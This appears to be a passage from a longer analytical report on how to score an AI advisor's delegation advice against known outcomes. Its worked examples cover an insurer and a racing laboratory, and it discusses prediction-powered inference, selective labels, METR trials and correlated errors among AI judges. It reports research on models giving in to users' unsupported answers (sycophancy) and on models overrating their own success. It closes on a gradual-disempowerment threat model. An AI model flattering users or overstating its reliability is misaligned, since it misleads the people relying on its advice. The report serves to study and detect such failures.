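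A model that is nearly certain of its answer may reasonably keep it despite one sentence about an unnamed professor. Shapira and colleagues accept that differences in confidence could explain differences between models, so they also compared each model with itself, before and after a measure to reduce sycophancy. One such measure was a system prompt that warned against agreeing too readily with the user and didn't mention other sources. The models then followed both users and credible sources less. The two drops were closely correlated, at 0.87 for the leading models and 0.90 for two small open ones.

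To look for a shared cause, the researchers identified in each small model 1,000 weights, out of billions, that supported sycophantic answers, and set them to zero. They chose these weights without using any prompts about outside sources. In Llama-3.1-8B, the rate of giving in to the user fell from 57% to 38% on the wordings used to choose the weights, while performance on unrelated tasks changed little.

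The model also became harder to correct. When Llama started with a wrong answer, a credible source that gave the right answer typically multiplied the odds of the right answer by about 460 before the change and by about 17 after it. The effect of a user's unsupported wrong answer fell less, from a factor of about 270 to 38. In the other model, Qwen2.5-7B, the two effects fell by similar amounts on a logarithmic scale. Of the weights the researchers then selected for following credible sources, 30% to 39% matched the sycophancy weights, compared with only about 1% of those selected for recalling facts.

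Nobody has shown the same mechanism inside the much larger models that an insurer would use, but the results with system prompts cover leading models. An insurer that adds "don't just agree with me" to its prompts should therefore repeat the fact-change test afterwards, because the audit may now have less influence on the advice too.

### A right difference at the wrong level

An advisor can pass all of these tests and still give the wrong recommendation. Suppose the clerks' error rate is still 6%, and the insurer is considering two AI systems that would get 9% and 15% of its claims wrong. The advisor estimates these error rates at 4% and 10%, regardless of who sells the systems or what the user thinks of them.

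| | First system | Second system | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True error rate | 9% | 15% | 6 points |
| Advisor's estimate | 4% | 10% | 6 points |
| Signed error | −5 points | −5 points | 0 |
| Advisor recommends | Delegate | Keep the clerks | |
| Right choice | Keep the clerks | Keep the clerks | |

The estimates differ by exactly the right amount, but both are 5 points too low, and the first recommendation is wrong. In the earlier formula, with no noise and no response to the user or supplier, the difference is

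(T₂ + b) − (T₁ + b) = T₂ − T₁

The true values differ, so they don't cancel as they would in an opinion probe, and the test can expose an advisor that ignores the evidence. The shared skew b still cancels, so the test cannot detect it.

The audits found 40 and 100 mistakes per 1,000 claims. They would produce this result if both suppliers had audited simple claims and each system made 50 more mistakes per 1,000 on the insurer's harder claims.

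Adding more systems to the test wouldn't reveal the skew if it were the same for all of them. A third system with a true rate of 12% would get an estimate of 7%, and the differences between estimates would still be right. The test does detect an error that grows with the true rate. An advisor that always estimated two thirds of the true rate would give the first two systems 6% and 10%, a difference of 4 points where the tester expected 6.

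A correct difference is enough for some decisions. An insurer that had already decided to use AI would choose the right system and know that it makes 600 fewer mistakes per 10,000 claims than the other. The skew matters when the insurer compares an estimate with a figure from another source, such as the 6% from its own records. If the advisor had also underestimated the clerks' error rate by 5 points, it would have compared 4% with 1% and correctly recommended the clerks. But the insurer can't assume that the two skews are equal, since the advisor in the earlier comparison underestimated an AI system's error rate by more than a human firm's.

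Advice about racing a rival can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a laboratory asks how likely a rival is to release a stronger system this year. The advisor estimates 60%, then lowers this to 40% after learning that the rival has lost its main chip supplier. If the true chances are 30% and 10%, the advisor has lowered its estimate by the right amount, but both estimates are 30 points too high. A laboratory that speeds up whenever it thinks the chance is above 35% would wrongly speed up both times.

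## Scoring the advice against known outcomes

A tester who knows the outcomes can measure the shared skew directly. In the earlier formula, an advisor that responds to neither opinion nor supplier gives the answer T + b + e. Subtracting the true value T leaves b + e, and averaging over many cases removes most of the noise e, which leaves approximately the skew b.

### From advice to claims that can be scored

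Suppose a trade association follows 100 insurers that are each about to hand claims to an AI system, and audits every system after six months. A tester can use these cases to score the advisor in five steps:

1. Turn the advice into a claim that someone can check. "Delegate" has no true value, but "this system will get 4% of household claims wrong in its first six months" does.
2. Record the advisor's estimate before anyone knows the outcome, with the date, the prompt and the model version.
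3. Draw the cases at random from the kind that the advisor will face in use.
4. Have auditors who haven't seen the estimates establish the outcomes, then subtract each outcome from its estimate.
5. Report the average of these signed errors separately from their spread.

Racing advice needs the same treatment. "Speed up" becomes a probability that a named rival will release a stronger system by a given date. One such forecast proves little, since a 60% chance is compatible with either result. But if an advisor's forecasts average 60% over 100 such questions and only 30 of the events happen, the mean signed error is +30 points. (The Brier score would penalize those forecasts too, but it squares the errors and so loses their direction.)

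Vivalt (2026) ran a large test of this type in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* Economists often file a public description of an experiment before they run it. Claude Opus 5 turned these descriptions into numerical questions without access to the results, and GPT-6 Astra checked the questions. Several models then forecast the answers without web access, and Vivalt scored each model on results that first appeared after its knowledge cutoff. Reviewers who had not seen the forecasts checked whether each question matched a published result.

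GPT-6 Astra had a median absolute error of 0.053 standard deviations on 862 questions from 21 papers, compared with 0.082 for predicting the average effect from the other papers. Scoring can therefore provide evidence for an advisor's accuracy as well as against it. Vivalt also asked each of the six models for a range that should contain the result 80% of the time. The ranges from five models contained it 75% to 83% of the time, but those from the oldest, GPT-5.1, did so only 65% of the time. The insurer's tester could ask for such ranges and check them in the same way.

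When Astra answered the same prompts twice, its forecasts differed by an average of 0.011 standard deviations, while they differed from the published results by an average of 0.098. Some of the second difference is sampling noise in the studies, but comparing Astra's answers only with each other would still have missed most of its error.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) studied a question close to delegation. They asked models how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 programming tasks, then had them try. They measured overconfidence as a mean signed error, the average predicted success rate minus the actual one. It was positive for every model tested, though most models were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from the others.

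In a second experiment, the models could accept or decline contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. Each model could do about half the tasks, so accepting everything would earn nothing on average and perfect judgment would earn 50 cents per contract. GPT-4.1 stayed overconfident after seeing its own failures, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline more contracts and earned more. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimates, so comparing the two would have revealed little wrong. The study's newest models were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the degree of overconfidence may have changed since.

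### How many cases a tester needs

Suppose the signed errors in the association's 100 cases average −5 points, with a standard deviation of 10. The standard error of the average is 10 ÷ √100 = 1 point, and the 95% interval is −5 ± 1.96, or about −7 to −3. The insurer can correct the advisor's estimate from 4% to 9%. Even the smallest skew in the interval would make the corrected estimate 7%, which is above the clerks' 6%, so the insurer keeps its clerks.

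The correction assumes that the advisor's error is about the same when it estimates 4% as when it estimates 15%. A tester can check this by looking at the cases with low estimates separately, or by fitting a line through estimates and outcomes. The ideal slope is 1, and in Vivalt's data it was 0.86 to 0.90 for three recent models.

The interval from −7 to −3 describes the average error. Errors on individual systems still have a standard deviation of 10 points, so the correction only reduces the typical error from √(5² + 10²) = 11.2 points to about 10. This correction is enough for an insurer that wants to minimize the expected number of mistakes, but an insurer that couldn't survive a 20% error rate should test the actual system.

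To estimate a skew to within a chosen margin, the tester needs about (1.96 × standard deviation ÷ margin)² cases. With a standard deviation of 10 points, a margin of 2 points gives (1.96 × 10 ÷ 2)² = 96.04, so the tester needs 97 cases. A margin of 1 point takes about four times as many, 385.

These figures assume that the cases are independent. If the 100 systems came from 20 suppliers, five from each, and errors on the same supplier's systems had a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the average would triple (1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3). The interval would widen to about −8.4 to −1.6. A skew of −1.6 would put the corrected estimate at 5.6%, so the insurer could no longer rule out that delegation was right. Vivalt's main sample had 1,459 questions but only 36 papers, so the main results give each paper equal weight.

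Scoring yes-or-no advice takes more cases than people tend to expect. Suppose the advisor gives the right recommendation in 60 cases out of 60. An advisor with a true error rate of e would do this with probability (1 − e)⁶⁰, which is still 5% when e is 4.9%. The perfect record is therefore consistent with a true error rate of nearly 5%. (With no mistakes, this upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of cases.) Getting the limit below 1% takes 299 cases without a mistake. The sample also needs cases where each answer is right, because if delegating was the right choice all 60 times, an advisor that always recommends it would have a perfect record.

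### Correcting many cheap answers with a few audits

Human audits cost much more than AI reviews. Suppose an insurer has already delegated 10,600 decisions and wants to know how many were wrong. It asks the AI advisor to review them all, and human auditors check a random 600.

| In the audited sample | Auditors find a mistake | Auditors find none |
|---|---|---|
| Advisor reports a mistake | 21 | 3 |
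| Advisor reports none | 33 | 543 |

The auditors found 54 mistakes (9%) and the advisor reported 24 (4%), so the advisor's mean signed error is −5 percentage points. Suppose it also reports mistakes in 4% of the other 10,000 decisions.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a formula for combining the two sources:

estimate = average of the AI's answers on unaudited cases − mean signed error on audited cases

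Here that is 4 − (−5) = 9%. The 95% interval is

estimate ± 1.96 × √(variance of signed errors ÷ n + variance of the AI's answers ÷ N)

where n is the number of audited cases and N the number of unaudited ones.

| Evidence | Estimated error rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Advisor on 10,000 decisions | 4% | 3.6% to 4.4% |
| Auditors on 600 decisions | 9% | 6.7% to 11.3% |
| Both | 9% | 7.0% to 11.0% |

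Using the AI advisor's reviews alone gives the narrowest interval but the wrong answer. Combining them with the 600 audits gives about the same precision as 820 audits would. More AI reviews would add almost no precision, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the audits. Even a million AI reviews would only narrow the margin from 1.96 points to 1.92.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that, for yes-or-no labels like these, the corrected estimate is unbiased for any number of audits, but it can still be imprecise. If the advisor had reported mistakes in 4% of claims, chosen at random, the combined margin would have been 2.8 points, wider than the 2.3 points from the auditors' labels alone.

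*PPI++* (2023) handles this by weighting the AI's answers by how informative they are, and its abstract claims intervals that always improve on those from the labeled data alone. That claim is too strong for small samples. *No Free Lunch* (2025) finds that, for one version of the weighted method, the AI's answers help only if their correlation with the true ones is at least about 1 ÷ √(n/2 − 2). This threshold is 0.35 with n = 20 audits and 0.06 with 600. The advisor's correlation in the example is 0.56. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents a software package that does not report such statistics with fewer than 15 human labels.

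The basic method also requires the audited cases to come from the same population as the rest. If the auditors had checked only claims that customers complained about, the formula would have applied the advisor's error on those claims to all 10,000.

### When the score is misleading

A tester who can't wait six months might score the advisor on old handovers whose results are already public. But the advisor may recall those results from its training text instead of predicting them. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) gives the example of a model that reads a 2021 statement by the US central bank. If its training text included later commentary, it doesn't have to infer from the statement that inflation is about to rise.

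Suppose the advisor remembers the exact published results of 70 out of 100 old handovers and is 5 points too low on the rest. Its mean signed error is −1.5 points, so the insurer would correct 4% to 5.5% and delegate by mistake. One test for memory is to give the model only a date and ask for an outcome that it could know only from later text. A good score suggests memory, but the tester can't simply compare it with chance, since a model that hasn't seen the outcome may not guess at random.

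*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) warns that later information can leak into a test in many ways. Besides using cutoff dates, Vivalt therefore screened for results that had come out early in talks, abstracts or the press, and required the models to report any results they recalled. The models recalled none from the remaining papers, but recognized some from papers Vivalt had already excluded for early disclosure. Recording estimates before the outcome exists is safer than any of these checks.

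Easy cases often produce results first. Suppose 70 of the association's 100 systems handle simple claims, which auditors can settle within weeks, and the advisor's estimates for these systems are 2 points too low on average. The other 30 handle injury claims, which take much longer to settle, and the estimates for those are 12 points too low. The overall skew is −5, but an early score would show only −2. The tester should fix the list of cases and the scoring date in advance, and report how many cases are still open.

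A similar loss can happen when a tester matches claims to results. Vivalt's models produced 14,103 questions from 39 papers, but only 1,459 reached the main analysis, largely because many had no matching published number. Vivalt acknowledges that well-documented studies may also be the easiest to forecast.

Auditors also make mistakes, and random mistakes increase the spread of the signed errors but not their average. On questions where Vivalt could estimate the sampling noise in the published results, subtracting it reduced Astra's mean squared error from 0.024 to 0.015, so more than a third of the apparent error came from noise in the reference answers.

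A consistent mistake by the auditors is worse because it shifts the average. If they miss a third of all errors, a system with a true error rate of 9% appears to have a rate of 6%, and the advisor's skew appears to be −2. The same thing happens when the tester measures a proxy instead of the outcome itself. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) discusses re-arrest as a proxy for reoffending, and an insurer might count complaints because they are easier to collect than audits. At a minimum, the insurer should measure its clerks and the AI system in the same way.

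### The outcome nobody sees

Once the insurer has delegated a claim, it can audit what the AI system did but can't observe what a clerk would have done with the same claim. Statisticians use the term "selective labels" when earlier decisions determine which outcomes can be observed. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains the standard example, which is bail. A court can learn whether a released defendant fails to appear for trial, but not whether a detained one would have. Medicine has long had a version of this problem because doctors give the definitive test for a disease only to selected patients. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) notes that this can bias estimates of how accurate a diagnosis is.

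Suppose a manager sends the simple half of the insurer's claims to the AI system and leaves the hard half with the clerks.

| | Clerks' error rate | AI system's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Simple claims | 3% (unobserved) | 3% |
| Hard claims | 9% | 15% (unobserved) |
| All claims | 6% | 9% |

The insurer's records contain only the two observed figures, 3% for the AI and 9% for the clerks. Anyone who scored the advice against them would conclude that the AI was three times as accurate as the clerks and that an advisor who recommended full delegation had been right.

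Without further assumptions, the AI's error rate on hard claims could be anything from 0% to 100%, so its rate on all claims could be anything from 1.5% to 51.5%. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) sets out conditions under which a tester can narrow this range. The recorded facts must account for which cases have a known outcome, and every type of case must have had some chance of having one. The manager's rule breaks the second condition. It would also break the first if the manager judged difficulty from an unrecorded phone call. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail even when the records contain everything the decision-maker knew.

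The insurer can avoid this problem by randomly assigning each of 2,000 incoming claims to the AI system or a clerk. Both groups then contain about the same mix of simple and hard claims, so the clerks' results show roughly how clerks would have handled the AI's share. Suppose each group has 1,000 claims, and the AI gets 90 wrong and the clerks 60. The AI's error rate is then 3 percentage points higher, with a 95% interval from about 0.7 to 5.3. With only 200 claims in each group, the same error rates would give an interval from about −2 to 8, which is too wide to show whether the AI or the clerks make more errors.

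The trial results in about 30 more mistakes than if the clerks had handled all 2,000 claims. Full delegation to the AI would result in 300 more per 10,000 claims. The insurer can also use the trial to score the advice. The advisor expected the AI's error rate to be 2 percentage points below the clerks', but it was 3 points above, so the predicted difference had a signed error of −5 points.

### The METR trial of AI coding tools

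METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial of this kind in early 2025, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on large software projects for five years on average. The developers listed real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

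Over 246 tasks, allowing AI increased the time taken by 19%. All the groups who had made predictions expected a decrease.

| Who estimated | Expected change in time | Signed error |
|---|---|---|
| Developers, before the tasks | −24% | −43 points |
| Developers, after the study | −20% | −39 points |
| 34 economics experts | −39% | −58 points |
| 54 machine-learning experts | −38% | −57 points |

The two groups of experts differed by 1 point on average, and both were wrong by almost 60 points. Using the tools hardly corrected the developers' view, so an insurer shouldn't treat staff impressions of a new system as a reference answer. The developers were wrong about the effect of AI even though they could tell long tasks from short ones. Their forecasts of how long individual tasks would take had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times when they could use AI and 0.59 when they couldn't.

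Becker and colleagues also used the developers' forecasts to adjust for task difficulty. By chance, the tasks with AI were slightly harder, and a plain comparison of average times would have given a slowdown of 34%. The adjustment reduced it to 19%. The 95% interval runs from 2% to 39%, so even if the slowdown was only 2%, the developers' first forecast was 26 percentage points too optimistic.

The forecasters were people, so the trial did not measure the skew of an AI advisor. Because all the forecasts concerned the same effect, the trial also provides only one case for judging how well people predict the results of delegation in general. Becker and colleagues warn against generalizing the slowdown to other developers, smaller projects or later tools.

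### Why the later trial is harder to read

The slowdown in the first trial is no longer a good guide to how AI tools affect developers' speed. METR (2026) began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025, covering 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and published the results the following February. For the ten developers who returned from the first trial, AI reduced task time by an estimated 18%, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the 47 new developers, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase.

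METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because people had begun to avoid working without AI. Some developers declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Lower pay, $50 an hour compared with $150 in the first trial, probably contributed. Some participants also left tasks unfinished when the coin toss meant they couldn't use AI.

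A coin toss can balance only the tasks that enter the trial. Suppose participants hold back tasks that would have taken 30% of their working time without AI, and AI would have cut the time on those tasks by 60%. If AI cut the time on the other tasks by 4%, the true saving would be 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 4 = 21%, about five times the saving measured in the trial. The first trial may also have had some of this bias. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* about holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

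METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but it has no reliable figure for how much. In a survey of 349 technical workers that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents gave lower estimates of how much more valuable their work had become, with medians from 1.4 to 2 times. METR asked about value in several ways and got broadly consistent answers, but it cautions that these answers may not match reality, and recalls how far developers in the first trial misjudged their own speed.

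Self-reported productivity gains have since grown. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, a METR report of November 2026 found that Anthropic employees using the company's best internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Benchmark scores for Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate. The two figures measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show how far, or in which direction, the employees' estimates were wrong. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR gave these estimates very little weight, partly because the employees had put little effort into answering informal polls.

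For future trials, METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, and fixed tasks that developers don't choose. The insurer has an advantage over METR because customers send in claims whether or not the staff want to handle them. If every claim is assigned by coin toss before anyone reads it, nobody can hold back the ones they would rather give to the AI.

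## Asking other models and human experts

An insurer that has no audits to check its advisor against might ask a second source whether the claims system will get only 4% of claims wrong. If the second source also estimates 4%, the strength of that evidence depends on how often the second source would give the same estimate when the first advisor is wrong. A source that makes different mistakes would rarely repeat a wrong estimate, but one that learned from similar text and uses the same supplier's figures might repeat it most of the time.

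### What extra advisors are worth

Suppose the errors of k advisors vary from case to case with variance σ², and the errors of any two advisors have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the advisors' average is

(kσ² + k(k − 1)ρσ²) ÷ k² = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

With independent errors (ρ = 0), the variance of the advisors' average error is σ²/k, so adding advisors always reduces it. With ρ = 0.5 and k = 10, the variance is 0.55σ², which is higher than the 0.5σ² from two independent advisors. The ten advisors are equivalent to 1 ÷ 0.55, or about 1.8, independent ones, and adding more cannot raise that number above 1 ÷ ρ = 2.

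A skew b shared by all the advisors adds b² to the mean squared error, no matter how many advisors there are. The table uses σ = 10 points.

| Advisors | Typical error, independent | Typical error, ρ = 0.5 | Typical error, ρ = 0.5 and a common skew of −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 points | 10.0 points | 11.2 points |
| 2 | 7.1 points | 8.7 points | 10.0 points |
| 10 | 3.2 points | 7.4 points | 8.9 points |
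| 100 | 1.0 point | 7.1 points | 8.7 points |

The correlation between advisors' errors, ρ, won't reveal a skew they share, because the calculation first subtracts each advisor's average error. Two advisors could both be 5 points too low on average and still have uncorrelated errors.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro overestimated the probability of 568 events from the forecasting site Metaculus by an average of 12, 7 and 14 percentage points respectively. If the true chance that a rival releases a stronger system were 30%, errors of that size would produce estimates of 42%, 37% and 44%. The laboratory that speeds up when that chance is above 35% would get the same wrong advice from all three models.

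Spiro also reports an average error correlation of 0.77, but this is weak evidence that the models reason alike. Each error is a forecast minus the outcome (0 or 1), which is the same for every model, so two forecasters who always said 50% would have an error correlation of 1 whatever their reasoning.

### Two findings about shared mistakes

Two studies give different impressions of how well a second model can check the first. Zhang and colleagues compared GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,264 items that both had answered. Both models were consistently wrong on 159 items, and the researchers calculated that independent errors would coincide on only about 45, which suggests that a second model is a poor check. Tan and colleagues' result suggests that it is a good one, because Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B kept giving the same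 wrong answer.

If the models' errors were independent, they would share 45 errors if each got about 438 items wrong (438 × 438 ÷ 4,264 = 45). Consistent errors made up only about 5% of each model's answers, or some 225 items, so the baseline of 45 seems to include errors of every kind. It is fairer to compare it with the 282 items that both models got wrong, consistently or not, which is about six times the baseline. At that rate, when one model was wrong, the other was also wrong about 64% of the time (282 ÷ 438).

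A second advisor's agreement is much stronger evidence for the insurer if that advisor repeats 9.6% of the first advisor's errors rather than 64%. Suppose the second advisor agrees 95% of the time when the first is right. If it repeats 64% of the first advisor's errors, its agreement multiplies the odds that the first is right by 0.95 ÷ 0.64, or about 1.5. That raises a probability of 50% to about 60%, which is roughly where delegating starts to make sense for the insurer. If it repeats only 9.6% of them, the factor is about 10 and the probability rises from 50% to 91%.

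The gap is partly due to different definitions of a shared error. Tan and colleagues counted an error as shared only if both models kept giving the same wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues don't say that the wrong answers had to match, so 64% is an upper limit on how often one model repeated the other's mistake. Their items also include several reworded copies of each question, so one hard question could account for many of the shared errors.

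The tasks also differ in format. Three of the four finance sets were multiple choice, which leaves few wrong answers to choose from. The trivia and science questions were open-ended, so 9.6% could still be far above chance. For example, if Llama had a fixed wrong answer to 10% of the questions, each picked at random from 20 plausible ones, it would match Qwen's mistake only 0.5% of the time.

The choice of models probably matters most. GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 are both strong commercial models, while Llama3.1-70B has five times as many parameters as Qwen2.5-14B and may simply have been able to answer many of the questions correctly. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared pairs of models on picking the better of two responses, using the same benchmark and the same definition of an error for every pair. Leading models from different companies had an average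 error correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.07 between a leading model and a small open one.

A second model can hold information that the first lacks. When Tan and colleagues also gave their error detector a second model's internal activations, its scores on self-consistent errors rose from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93.

### Panels of models

The largest of these studies also found that better models share more of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random wrong answers would match 33% of the time. Among 349 models on a second set of questions, mostly with ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

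Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers slightly more often (by 2 percentage points in the first set). Accuracy had a larger effect. If one model of a pair was more accurate by one standard deviation, agreement on wrong answers was 5.5 points higher. An insurer that picks the best model from each of three companies may therefore get three models that make much the same mistakes.

Researchers use the variance formula to express a panel's value as the equivalent number of independent judges, k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ). Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel to check product labels for online shops.

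| Panel | Study | Average error correlation | Worth in independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | Hossain and colleagues | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Nine models from seven developers | Kohli | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| 21 combinations of model and prompt | *SynthAVE* | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Five small open models with two prompts each | Hossain and colleagues | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Six leading and five small open models | Hossain and colleagues | 0.19 | 3.8 |

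A panel with more independent judges isn't always more accurate. On the main benchmark, a majority vote of the three leading models was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for the mixed panel of eleven. On a set of safety questions, the mixed panel did better (71.3% against 68.0%). Kohli's panel did no better than its best member, and on one dataset it did 6.5 points worse, though identifying the best member requires known answers. The panel in *SynthAVE* beat all its members.

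Kohli's nine models all agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those. Nine equally accurate judges whose errors were independent would have been wrong on about 0.02%. In the same data, unanimity still multiplied the odds of a right verdict by about 3.9. A single model's agreement with itself multiplied the odds by 1.2 to 2.3, although on different tasks.

Wrong reference answers may inflate these correlations, because every judge that answers those questions correctly is marked wrong. Suppose two judges make independent mistakes on 5% of two-option questions, and 3% of the reference answers are wrong. Both judges would appear to be about 92% accurate, and their errors would appear to have a correlation of about 0.33. The three leading models in the table also averaged 92%. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random label errors barely changed the correlation among their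 ten open judges, but those judges were wrong so often that a few bad labels would make little difference. Kohli's reference answers were majority opinions among 100 people, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable minority readings.

*Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that clearer scoring instructions made AI judges agree more with each other but not more with humans, so increasing agreement among the judges does not solve the problem.

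### AI judges without a reference answer

The insurer could also ask a second model whether the first advisor's answer is right, but a model that would make the same mistake would rate that answer as correct.

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 40 questions on mathematics and reasoning and with BFF-Bench, a set of 160 business and finance questions written by financial professionals. Six models answered the questions, and three experts marked each answer. The researchers dropped the 14% of answers on which the experts reached no clear verdict. They then gave a judge model one right and one wrong answer to the same question and asked it to pick the right one.

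The judges had also given their own answers to the questions, so the researchers could separate the questions each judge got right from those it got wrong. The table shows how well GPT-4o, as a judge, agreed with the experts, on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Reference answer in the judge's prompt | Questions GPT-4o had got right | Questions GPT-4o had got wrong |
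|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o's own answer | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| An expert's answer | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Without a reference answer, GPT-4o was a good judge mainly of questions it could already answer. On the questions it couldn't, using its own wrong answer as a reference made it a worse judge, while using an expert's answer closed most of the gap. GPT-4o is an old model, and a current one would get more of these questions right. But an insurer that doesn't know the true error rate also doesn't know whether the judge can answer its question correctly.

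An expert can check a model-written reference instead of writing one. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, five judges had an average agreement of 0.46 with no reference, 0.61 with a GPT-4o answer that experts had checked, and 0.69 with an expert's own answer. A subtly wrong reference reduced it to 0.21. Checking matters because 15 of the 40 references that GPT-4 originally supplied for the mathematics and reasoning questions had a wrong answer or faulty reasoning.

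An AI judge can also distort a comparison between advisors. Kim and colleagues graded models against the answers of strong models, which served as judges. The judges overrated models weaker than themselves because they marked shared mistakes as correct. They also underrated stronger models. An insurer that chose its advisor this way would favor one that shares the judge's biases.

### Getting independent estimates from people

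A human expert's estimate is independent evidence only if the AI's advice hasn't influenced it. Suppose the advisor says 4% and an expert who hasn't seen this would say 10%. The average is 7%, so the insurer keeps its clerks, who get 6% wrong. If the expert sees the advice first and moves halfway toward it, to 7%, the average becomes 5.5% and the insurer delegates. The two estimates are also closer, although nobody has learned anything new about the claims system. The insurer should record the expert's estimate and reasons before showing the advice, then record any revision separately.

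Spiro looked for this kind of influence in Metaculus forecasts on 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched. The forecasts moved toward the models' answers, but no more than they would have if forecasters had simply been learning about the real outcome. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and Metaculus forecasters are unusually skilled, so the result gives an insurer little reason to think that staff who ask a chatbot first are not influenced by it.

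The experts should have different information, and different job titles don't guarantee that. The economists and machine-learning experts in METR's first trial, for example, made almost the same wrong forecast. For the claims system, the insurer could ask a claims handler who knows the hard cases, an auditor at a company that already uses the system, and one of the supplier's engineers. The experts should also have different interests. A handler who fears losing their job and an engineer who wants the sale have reasons to err in opposite directions, so if both expect an error rate of 9%, self-interest probably doesn't explain their agreement.

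People may share an AI's skew even if they never consult it, because models learn from human writing. Spiro compared average errors by topic and found a similar pattern in the models' forecasts and in human forecasts made before ChatGPT (a correlation of 0.87). The comparison covered only five topics, so this could be chance. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators are equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, about twice the equivalent number for the nine models. That estimate assumes annotators are interchangeable, so it can't detect a bias shared by a particular group of experts.

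Experts need their own track records, scored against outcomes in the same way as the advisor's. In Spiro's data, the Metaculus crowd had a Brier score of 0.084, compared with 0.161 to 0.183 for the three models, although the crowd could update its forecasts as news arrived.

If the expert and the advisor estimate the same cases, the insurer can also measure the correlation between their errors and work out how much weight to give each. Suppose that, after correction for skew, the expert's typical error is 5 points and the advisor's is 10. If the errors are independent, the best average gives the expert a weight of 10² ÷ (5² + 10²) = 0.8, and its typical error is about 4.5 points. If the correlation is 0.5, the best weight for the advisor is zero. In general, the less accurate of two sources adds nothing to an average once the correlation reaches the ratio of the smaller typical error to the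 larger, here 5 ÷ 10.

### When the sources disagree

If the advisor estimates 4% and the expert 9% for the same claims over the same period, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. If three leading models estimate 4% and one expert estimates 9%, counting votes doesn't settle it either, because the models may be worth only about 1.4 independent judges and could all be skewed the same way. The insurer also shouldn't side with the expert just because the expert is human.

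Disagreement helps show where checking is worthwhile. When at least one of Kohli's nine models dissented, the majority was right only 63% of the time, compared with 91% when all nine agreed. An insurer that can afford only a few audits could start with the types of claim on which its sources disagree, then add a random sample of the rest to look for errors that the sources share.

The insurer should also ask each source what its estimate is based on. The expert might say that the supplier measured its track record only on simple claims. The insurer can check this by asking the supplier for a list of the audited claims. If the expert is right, the insurer has a reason to distrust the 4% figure, regardless of whose judgment is better.

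## Judging advice whose results come too late

The insurer can check the 4% figure within months, by auditing claims or by asking the supplier which claims it counted. Other parts of the advice take longer to check. If the insurer gives its claims to an AI system and lets most of its clerks go, it will find out only after a year or two how well the remaining staff can still judge a difficult claim. By then it may be unable to take the work back. Similarly, a laboratory that speeds up won't know how its rival will respond until the rival has done so.

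### Losses that build up slowly

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that such losses could add up to people losing control of the economy, culture and the state, without any AI system seizing it. These institutions serve people fairly well partly because they depend on human work, so they would have less reason to serve people as AI replaced that work. Companies that kept strict human oversight would lose business to companies that didn't. Companies and workers would also stop investing in skills that they expected AI to take over ("anticipatory disinvestment"), which would make the switch to AI harder to avoid. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of influence could become effectively irreversible, even while the economy was growing.

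This argument is about a possible future, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. The insurer could still have its problem if AI never improved again, because its clerks could still get out of practice.

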